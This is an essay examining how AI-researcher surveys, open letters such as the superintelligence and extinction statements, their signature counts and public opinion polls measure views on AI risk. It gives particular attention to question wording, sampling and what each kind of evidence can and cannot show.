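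In 2022 AI Impacts asked some researchers the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and asked others for the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second (Grace 2022). The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Chance may explain part of the difference, because different people answered the two questions. People may also find a danger more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

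AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its method, explains that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. One of the four, new in 2023, set a time limit of 100 years. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single phrase, though all four wordings prompt respondents to consider catastrophe.

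Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made that objection to the 2023 survey and also pointed to the effective altruism movement, whose supporters have increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. A person who has never thought about human extinction may write 5% because 0% seems overconfident. That answer doesn't show that the person worries about extinction or would sign a statement about it.

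O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because a person can put the chance of a disaster at 10% and still worry more about job losses or deepfakes, which are already happening. Signing the extinction statement falls between the two measures, since it requires more than admitting that extinction is possible but doesn't require anyone to rank it first.

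Wording has an even larger effect on predictions of when AI will outperform people. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it's hard to see how this could take 56 years longer. AI Impacts doesn't know the full explanation.

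Readers can also misread a survey question when they interpret the results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, asked the panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The experts' average answer was 23%. The institute at first reported this as the probability of the scenario, but corrected its report after a critic objected. A panel member who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to wrongly call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

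Even with a perfect sample and perfect wording, a survey measures only what researchers believe. Expertise in AI research does not make someone good at predicting its effects on humanity, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions against treating AI experts as skilled forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete most day-long programming tasks reliably by 2030, while people with strong records in forecasting competitions expected it by 2028. Signature lists also measure only beliefs, and unlike forecasts, signatures cannot be scored for accuracy.

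### Why researchers disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of P(doom), an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, differ so much. Published estimates from prominent people range from about 0% for Yann LeCun to 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, and both men signed the Asilomar principles.

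Field found two main groups. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), one group sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low estimates, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. The first group would naturally look for safety in better engineering and sensible use. The second might think that a system able to resist its users needs a completely different approach.

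In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources. One explanation is that learning the arguments makes people worry, in which case an average across all researchers gives too much weight to those who have never looked into the matter. Another is that people who are already worried seek out the arguments, while sceptics see no reason to. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it was taken at one point in time. It would help to follow researchers over time, starting before they know anything about the subject.

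In Field's survey, 78% nevertheless agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This suggests that many people in the "tool" group could sign a text as mild as the 2015 research-priorities letter, even if they thought the "agent" group was badly mistaken.

### Specialists in risk and a survey from October 2026

Some surveys ask only people who work on AI's harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. Its 272 participants included researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions, which the organisers checked with questions at the start.

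The organisers could calculate a response rate for only part of their recruitment. They invited 826 experts through two channels, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants joined in other ways, so nobody knows how many people like them saw the study and ignored it.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if developers and governments did not add more safeguards. AI Impacts' median was also 10%, but for a very different outcome. "Catastrophic" in the NDTV report meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A major cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the two 10% figures should not be quoted together as evidence of agreement on extinction.

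In a more recent survey, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% thought that companies should slow down development of the most advanced systems. Of the respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even so, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

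Sandle's report that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development was probably based on the same survey. Both figures can be right if at least one in ten wanted to stop. But Cybernews surveyed only 103 researchers. Even if it had picked them at random, the true share in favour of slowing down could be anywhere from about 30% to 50%, and people who answer a news site's online survey are not a random sample. The result is useful because it is the only one here from after the summer's incidents, but a repeat of the AI Impacts survey would be far more convincing.

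### The question about halting AGI research

The survey question closest to the superintelligence statement comes from a survey of the scientific society AAAI's community, published in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, and 67% gave a university as their main affiliation. AAAI doesn't say in the introduction how many people it invited, so readers can't calculate the response rate.

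AAAI asked whether researchers should halt work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) until there was a way to fully control such systems. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reported that about 70% opposed a halt. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* described the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

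Someone who thinks a halt is desirable but unenforceable has a very different view from someone who thinks it is a bad idea. Critics of the superintelligence statement, such as Dean Ball, also doubted that anyone could safely enforce it. If AAAI had asked about the aim and its enforcement separately, its result would be much easier to compare with the statement.

The AAAI question and the statement also differ in scope, since the question was about stopping AGI research, including work in university departments, and the statement is about prohibiting the development of superintelligence. A researcher could want to build AGI, which would match people at most tasks, and still want to prohibit superintelligence. News reports can confuse AGI with superintelligence. SiliconANGLE (2025) defined AGI to explain the statement and wrote that the signers wanted to suspend AGI's development, although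 the text it quoted names only superintelligence.

The conditions also differ. Engineers might demonstrate full control or show that it is impossible. The statement asks for scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which could be easier or harder to get. I think the 70% is decent evidence that most AAAI respondents in early 2025 would not have supported a general halt to advanced AI research. It is weak evidence about the superintelligence statement, which came out seven months after the report.

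Many respondents supported some restrictions. In the survey's section on ethics and safety, about 61% named regulation as a key way to make AI safe. TechSpot reported that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned if private companies developed it, which would change the industry much more than a six-month pause.

AAAI's figures may be based on fewer answers than the total suggests. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only slightly over 55% chose AI reasoning. Most of the percentages in the ethics and safety section, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, match whole numbers of people out of 160, which is about a third of the 475 respondents. The people who chose that section were presumably more interested in safety than the others, so self-selection can affect a survey after people have agreed to take part.

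### Matching survey results to statements

Supporters and critics of an open statement often cite a survey that covered something else. The table lists the closest survey question for each of several statements.

| Statement | Closest survey question | Result | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research-priorities letter (2015) | How much should society prioritise AI safety research? (AI Impacts, 2024) | 72% wanted more or much more | Very little |
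| Extinction statement (2023) | How likely is extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? (AI Impacts, 2024) | Median 10% | A probability is not a priority |
| Pause letter (2023) | What global pace of AI progress would make you most optimistic? (AI Impacts, 2024) | 34% slower, 29% the current pace, 34% faster | Nobody asked about a complete stop |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Should AGI research halt until people can fully control the systems? (AAAI, as TechSpot reported) | About 70% opposed | AGI is not superintelligence |

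The letter and survey in the first row match most closely, and the survey supports the letter. If the respondents are reasonably typical, most AI researchers want more safety research, which is roughly what LeCun and Yudkowsky both endorsed by signing the 2015 letter. Grace and colleagues had also found broad agreement on this in 2023. Someone who wants to claim a consensus on AI safety can cite this result without exaggerating.

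For the extinction statement, the evidence is more mixed. A researcher who put the risk at 10% could reasonably call reducing it a global priority, but another who gave the same number might think that nothing useful can be done yet, or that the estimate is too vague to guide governments. No survey here asked researchers to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, the comparison that signers endorsed.

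Researchers are evenly divided about the pace of development. The share who wanted AI to advance much more slowly rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024, but most of those who preferred a slower pace did not want a drastic change. Some of that 9% might have signed the pause letter. The survey doesn't show whether other respondents would have, because someone could prefer a permanently slower pace to a sudden stop, or want a six-month stop followed by faster progress.

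The same survey shows that people can agree about the danger without agreeing about what to do. Around 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, and 34% wanted slower progress. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of those who saw a risk that large, or 17% of all respondents, did not choose a slower pace. These respondents may expect AI to prevent other disasters, or think that slower progress would not make it safer.

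I found no survey question that matches *Pacing the Frontier*. A question about developing tools for pacing AI would probably get a large majority in favour, as mild proposals usually do.

### Expert assessments

Governments and scientific societies sometimes ask a group of experts to review the evidence and write a report. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the largest example in AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts. The writers had the final say over the text. The report has a much broader base than a letter by one campaign group, but the organisers chose the writers for their knowledge and did not try to make them a representative sample of the field.

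The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts. For example, it reports that expert opinion varies widely on the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, and it sets out the evidence behind the different views. It doesn't recommend particular policies, so a contributor can accept its account of the risks without supporting a pause, a ban or any other remedy. A reader who cites the report as an endorsement of one of these remedies goes beyond what the contributors agreed to.

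But the report doesn't say how many of its authors hold each view, so "some experts" could mean five people or fifty. Bengio has also signed all four major statements compared earlier. Citing the report as independent confirmation of his views would be circular, but his signatures are no reason to distrust a report that so many others worked on.

Unlike the international report, the AAAI report prints the community's survey answers beside each chapter. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose the panel's 24 members. They included Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, and Oren Etzioni, who had complained about one-sided coverage of AI's risks. In the chapter on reasoning, the panel stressed the value of methods that guarantee correct answers, but only 37.4% of respondents thought that a process needed such a guarantee to count as reasoning. AAAI suggested that the field should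 do more to explain why these methods are important. Whether or not the panel was right, its members did not represent their colleagues' views on this point.

### What researchers believe about each other

Researchers may not know what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested this in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on language and produced today's chatbots. The survey, run in May and June 2022, asked researchers for their opinions on controversial statements and for predictions of how the other respondents would answer. Only about 5% of the researchers it targeted took part, so its figures for the whole field are uncertain. But the predictions were about the people who answered the survey, and some were badly wrong.

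The largest errors concerned scaling, the strategy of improving existing methods with more data and computing power. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also overestimated how many people saw benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, as useful, and underestimated support for ideas from linguistics and other disciplines. Michael and colleagues called these mistakes "false sociological beliefs".

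One possible reason for the overestimates of support for scaling is that supporters were more visible than doubters. Companies heavily publicized each larger model, and few people write papers to say they are unconvinced. A researcher who judged opinion by the news would have overestimated support even if everyone had answered honestly when asked.

People can also underestimate how many colleagues share a worry. AAAI describes how AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after earlier exaggerated promises had damaged the field's reputation. In such a field, a researcher who privately worries about advanced AI may hear nobody else mention it, conclude that she is unusual and say nothing either. If her colleagues do the same, each person's silence reinforces everyone else's mistake. The postdoc and professor at Asilomar, who were secretly studying AI safety without telling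 each other, were a small example.

Respondents to the NLP survey split almost exactly in half on the importance of AGI, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A worried researcher in 2022 could therefore expect to find many colleagues who agreed with her, provided they were willing to say so.

A signature list can correct an underestimate of how many researchers hold a view, even though it can't measure how many do. Suppose 55 of the 100 researchers in a department think that AI's risks deserve serious attention, but everyone guesses that only 10 do. Then 30 sign a public letter. The list misses 25 people who agree, so it is a poor estimate of the department's views. But it sets a minimum of 30, which is enough to prove that the guess of 10 was far too low.

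Publishing the list also lets people know what their colleagues know. If each researcher had learned about the 30 in a private email, she might still have kept quiet, thinking that the others hadn't heard and would find her worries odd. Once the letter is public and widely discussed, she can assume that her colleagues have seen the names and know that she has too. CAIS wanted the extinction statement to create this kind of common knowledge. It depends on people paying attention, which is one reason a list with famous names creates it better than a table in an academic paper.

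A well-publicised survey would give the 100 researchers a more accurate figure, and those afraid to sign a letter could answer it anonymously. But it wouldn't tell a junior researcher whether her supervisor agreed with her. The two methods could work well together, with a survey to measure how common an opinion is and a letter for people willing to defend it publicly.

A letter may replace one false belief with another. If the 30 signers include the most famous people in the department, everyone may start to think that 90 of the 100 agree, and the 45 who don't may stop speaking up. O'Donovan and colleagues warned of something similar in their survey of AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) quoted them as saying that the wide range of views in the field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

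## Public figures, mass signing and public opinion

The superintelligence statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition it calls for. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in". A survey of researchers could settle only the first condition. The second in effect gives the public a veto, which none of the earlier major statements did. FLI didn't set a threshold for buy-in or say which country's public it meant, but a poll is the obvious way to measure it, and FLI published one alongside the statement. Readers can therefore compare the signature list with a poll on nearly the same question.

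The definition of superintelligence varies even within FLI's material. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin wrote "most cognitive tasks" in the press release. An AI that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the release's definition but not the preamble's.

### What each part of the launch list shows

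FLI released the statement on 22 October 2025, the publication date of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It had more than 700 signers at launch, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. FLI promoted the list as a broad coalition, but signatures from scientists, political figures and celebrities are evidence of different things.

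The signatures of Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell show that some leading AI researchers will publicly support a prohibition. Their signatures on the extinction statement did not show this, because it did not call for any particular policy.

FLI also advertised the signatures of five Nobel laureates, but only Hinton won his prize for work on AI, so only his signature should count as evidence of what AI experts think. Frank Wilczek won his for particle physics and John Mather for cosmology. Daron Acemoğlu is an economist, and Beatrice Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. Acemoğlu's research on automation and Fihn's experience of campaigning for a weapons ban are relevant to the statement, arguably more so than Wilczek's and Mather's work in physics.

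The political signers include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Their signatures show that prominent people on both the American right and left are willing to publicly oppose a rush to superintelligence. But FLI chose whom to approach. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his White House staff wanted fewer limits on AI. An organiser can make a list look balanced with one willing person from each camp, so the list's breadth doesn't measure how many voters in either camp agree.

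The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the breadth of the list "demonstrates that opinions are changing". Showing that would require asking similar people the same question at two different times. Bengio, Hinton and Russell had already been worried for years, and the list doesn't record what Bannon or Rice thought about superintelligence in 2023.

Prince Harry and Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am mainly brought publicity. Bloomberg Government put Harry before Hinton in its headline, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* named no scientist in its headline at all. (Transformer disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.)

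Some celebrities seem to have signed for reasons largely unrelated to the preamble. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, and said this is what technology companies mean by "superintelligence". These are objections to existing products. Fry thought superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never agree that it was safe, and the conditional prohibition would be permanent.

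The celebrities' signatures still have some value. Prince Harry's signature is not evidence of what scientists think, but the statement also calls for the public's consent, and his opinion counts towards that exactly as much as anyone else's.

### From 700 names to 134,015

The number of signers rose quickly. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000 signers in its launch coverage, and by 6:10 that evening the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 15,000. thezvi saw 32,214 while writing about the statement, and CAIS soon reported more than 50,000. FLI's index of letters later showed 134,015.

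Signatures rose twentyfold in a day because twenty times as many people had heard of the statement, not because opposition to superintelligence had grown that much. In the formula used earlier for the number of signers, the launch publicity raised *a*, the share of people who hear about a text, and probably left *p*, the share who agree with it, almost unchanged.

Some signatures also came from outside FLI's form. An undated copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The total is probably lower because the copy is older. Members of a campaign group are even less typical of the public than people who heard about the statement through news coverage of Prince Harry.

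As a measure of public opinion, 134,015 signatures are almost useless. Even if every signer were an American adult, they would make up only about one in 2,000 of the country's 267 million adults. FLI's poll suggests that 64% of American adults, or around 170 million people, hold a similar view. Treating the signers as the only Americans who want a prohibition would therefore understate support by a factor of more than a thousand. The signatures aren't evidence of majority support either. FLI's poll had only 2,000 respondents, but it is far more informative because it also counted people who disagreed.

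Large totals also lead some people to overstate the signers' credentials. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* claims that "over 33,700 experts" signed the pause letter, which was open to anyone. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, on the campaign site Team Human, refers to "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" calling for a delay to superintelligence. A hurried reader might think that hundreds of Nobel laureates had signed.

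### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the creators' pledge

In March 2026 FLI backed a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), its five parts cover human control, concentration of power, protection of human experience, human agency and company accountability. The declaration repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence and also calls for an off-switch for powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

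The declaration's additional demands may have attracted signers, although adding demands usually puts signers off. A teachers' union has an interest in clauses about children, an actors' union in clauses about replacing people, and religious groups in clauses about family and relationships. Each could accept the other demands to get its own, so an organisation's endorsement doesn't show that it signed because of superintelligence. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, also endorsed the declaration, as did Bengio, Bannon, Rice and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

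Cuthbertson (2026) reported in *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* that the declaration's organisers deliberately left out industry figures of the kind who had signed earlier letters. He noted that some signers of the 2023 letter later started their own AI companies. Leaving industry out protects the declaration from the charge that its signers want to slow down their competitors. It also means that readers cannot infer a chief executive's opinion from the absence of their signature.

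The number of endorsing organisations is also a poor figure to quote. The American Federation of Teachers has well over a million members, while other endorsers appear to be one-person businesses, including a photographer and a travel agent. The list includes the French Center for AI Safety and the Human Line Project twice each, and a few of the "organisations" are people's names. Project Liberty Institute said in an attached note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Most other endorsers attached no such note, but they may have had reservations too.

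Team Human, a pledge promoted by online video creators in autumn 2026, has one demand, a global slowdown through international agreements. Its site emphasizes reach more openly, advertising creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, led by the engineer Mark Rober with 83.1 million. That total counts subscribers, not signers, and includes anyone who follows five of the channels five times. The creators signed for different reasons. Lindsay Nikole named the environment, Jenny Hoyos named misinformation, and the channel Joseph's Machines mentioned the AI agents that hacked a company in July.

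The site asks for a postcode so that CAIS can deliver each signature to the right representative. Signatures are quite a good measure of how many people a campaign can mobilise. A politician who receives 5,000 names from one district learns that 5,000 constituents care enough to fill in a form, and their views may matter more at an election than those of a majority who don't care much.

### FLI's two polls

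The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the poll published with the statement. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, then answered questions about benefits, risks and policy. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

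Transformer split the 64% into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be safe. Only the 34% chose the position closest to the statement's text. The "never" group could also sign the statement, since it would prohibit superintelligence for now, but they might be angry if scientists declared it safe and companies started building it.

Max Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose the fastest option. It therefore includes the 31% who were in neither that group nor the 64%, some of whom may not have had an opinion. The 64% is a much better summary of opposition, and it is still a majority.

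Respondents also seemed willing to support several kinds of caution at once. In the same poll, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or may just have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

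FLI ran another poll, of 1,004 likely voters, on 19 and 20 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69% agreed and 9% disagreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and most scientists thought it could be built safely and kept under control. The question was worded much like the statement, so the result is the most direct evidence of what American voters think of it. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially on subjects they have rarely thought about, and FLI's question included no argument against a prohibition.

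For other questions in the February poll, FLI asked respondents which of two opposing statements they preferred. In the main pair, Statement A was that AI should serve people, with humans in charge, protection for children, strong privacy rights, no concentration of power and accountable companies. Statement B was that progress should be fast, heavy rules should be avoided, safety should come mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets should decide what works. Respondents preferred A by 80% to 10%.

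Paired statements remove the bias towards "yes", because someone who tends to agree with everything can't agree with both. However, the pollster writes both statements, and here A offered far more things to like. A voter who wanted privacy and protection for children but also fast progress had no statement that fitted. A fairer test would let supporters of light regulation write B. Asking about each part separately would also help, and FLI did this for several topics. On human control alone the result was 77% to 11%, so bundling doesn't fully explain the large majority.

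The poll's margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1, so after weighting, the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 435. That is easily enough to distinguish 69% from 9%, but not from the 64% found the previous autumn, in a poll that asked a different question of a different population. The two polls therefore don't show that opposition is growing.

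### What independent pollsters found

A campaign group's poll deserves more suspicion than an independent one, because the group can choose the questions and decide whether to publish the results. FLI encouraged independent researchers to run similar studies, and several have since asked related questions.

In a probability poll, the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them volunteer. The best recent example is AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while a quarter thought the pace was about right. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, which is close to FLI's result on human control.

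The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence directly that month, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from summer 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks. The question began "Some experts have proposed", which may have made the idea sound more respectable. Verasight reported no version without those words, so we can't tell how much difference they made.

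| Poll | Question about | For caution | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour | 16% opposed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Developing superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once proven safe | 5% as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until conditions hold | 69% agreed | 9% disagreed |
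| Labow, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |
| Mousicos, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligence | 58% opposed | Not given |

The results are similar considering how much the questions differ, so I think it is very unlikely that FLI's wording created the majority, although it may have added several points. An earlier pair of polls gives some idea of the size of such effects. The AIMS article describes a 2023 question from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute on which 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. On a more detailed version of the question, 72% still preferred to slow it down, but 15% preferred to speed it up.

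However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it. This is consistent with the polls on superintelligence, since a ban on one kind of AI would leave most of the industry running. It is harder to reconcile with FLI's poll, in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. People may support a pause when asked only about that, but prefer slowing down when it is also an option.

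Fear of extinction is also less common than support for a prohibition. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans in an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. This was the lowest share for any risk it described, well below hacking (73%) and job losses (65%). FLI, however, listed extinction among its respondents' highest-rated reasons against advanced AI. FLI had asked about expert-level and superhuman systems, while the October question concerned AI in general, so both results can be right. At least some people who would support the superintelligence statement don't think extinction is very likely.

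The polls also provide the evidence of change that a signature list can't. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
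| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared around then, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. Since then the figure has moved by no more than two points, despite the superintelligence statement, which drew 134,015 signers, and the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Attitudes to superintelligence could have changed without affecting how people feel about AI in daily life, but these numbers don't support CAIS's claim.

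### How experts and the public answered the same questions

In FLI's press release, Tegmark claims that experts, like the public, want a ban. Some experts do, as their signatures show, but a Pew study suggests that AI experts as a group are much more optimistic about AI than the public is.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Pew also put many of the same questions to AI experts it found through AI conferences (1,013 of them, according to eWeek). Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect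 on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

A reader who took the signers of FLI's statement as typical AI experts would therefore think experts are more alarmed about AI than the public, when they are less alarmed. Pew did not ask about superintelligence in these questions, and someone can be excited about medical AI while wanting to prohibit superintelligence. Still, most respondents to the AAAI survey opposed halting AGI research. FLI can fairly claim that most Americans and many eminent scientists want superintelligence to wait, but it has no similar evidence about most AI experts.

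The experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better, or because they chose the field out of enthusiasm and earn their living from it. Pew's survey can't separate these explanations. Both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough. Those shared concerns are a better starting point for finding common ground than a ban.

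Elon University's *Poll*, from July 2025, also found the public considerably more negative than experts, in this case about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Elon canvassed several hundred experts instead of drawing a random sample, so Pew's comparison is stronger, but neither comparison supports the idea that people worry about AI because experts on average do.

### Does hearing that experts agree change minds?

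Organisers of open letters hope that the names will persuade people. The best evidence on whether expert agreement persuades people comes from research on climate change. *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 10,527 people recruited online. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group read this and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

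The 97% message substantially reduced people's misperceptions of what scientists believe. The reduction was 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 68% of the control group. People's own beliefs about climate change shifted much less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. The larger shift would move an average person past only about 54% of the control group. The effect on worry was about as small, and too uncertain to rule out zero. The message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the claim about a crisis made no further difference.

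If people respond to AI letters as they did to the climate messages, a successful letter would change their view of what experts believe far more than their support for a prohibition. The climate messages worked best on people who had most underestimated the agreement among scientists, including people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists. A letter might have the most effect on people who assume that no serious scientist worries about AI.

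The climate message "97% of climate scientists agree" describes a share of a field, and several studies support it. AI campaigners, however, cannot honestly make an equivalent claim about superintelligence. They could write that 51% of the researchers who answered one survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, but this measures concern, not agreement on a policy. "134,015 people signed" may sound like a consensus message, but it doesn't show what share of any group agrees.

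Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether the names on an AI statement change readers' opinions, or whether celebrities help. It would be fairly easy to run one. Researchers could show every participant the text of the superintelligence statement, followed by the names of Bengio and Hinton for one group, Bannon and Beck for a second, Harry and Meghan for a third, and no names for a fourth. With 1,000 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference in support of about six percentage points. A particularly interesting question is whether Bannon's name would gain more support among Republicans than it would lose among Democrats. Even if it didn't, his signature might be worth having for the press coverage.

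### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement often argued that talk of existential risk makes people care less about harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then measured how concerned participants were about different dangers.

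Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. At least among ordinary readers, more concern about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about another. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms, which fits the October 2026 poll, in which far more people worried about job losses and hacking than about extinction.

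The experiments answer the most common version of the objection quite well, but critics such as Timnit Gebru and her colleagues were also worried about institutions. Parliaments have limited hours for hearings, foundations have fixed budgets, and newspapers have limited front-page space. A minister could care equally about biased software and extinction and still have time for only one bill. Reading a few headlines in an online survey also differs from years of coverage led by famous scientists. To test the concern about institutions, researchers would have to compare what legislators debated and funders paid for before and after the letters. Because ChatGPT arrived at about the same time, the letters' effect would be hard to isolate.
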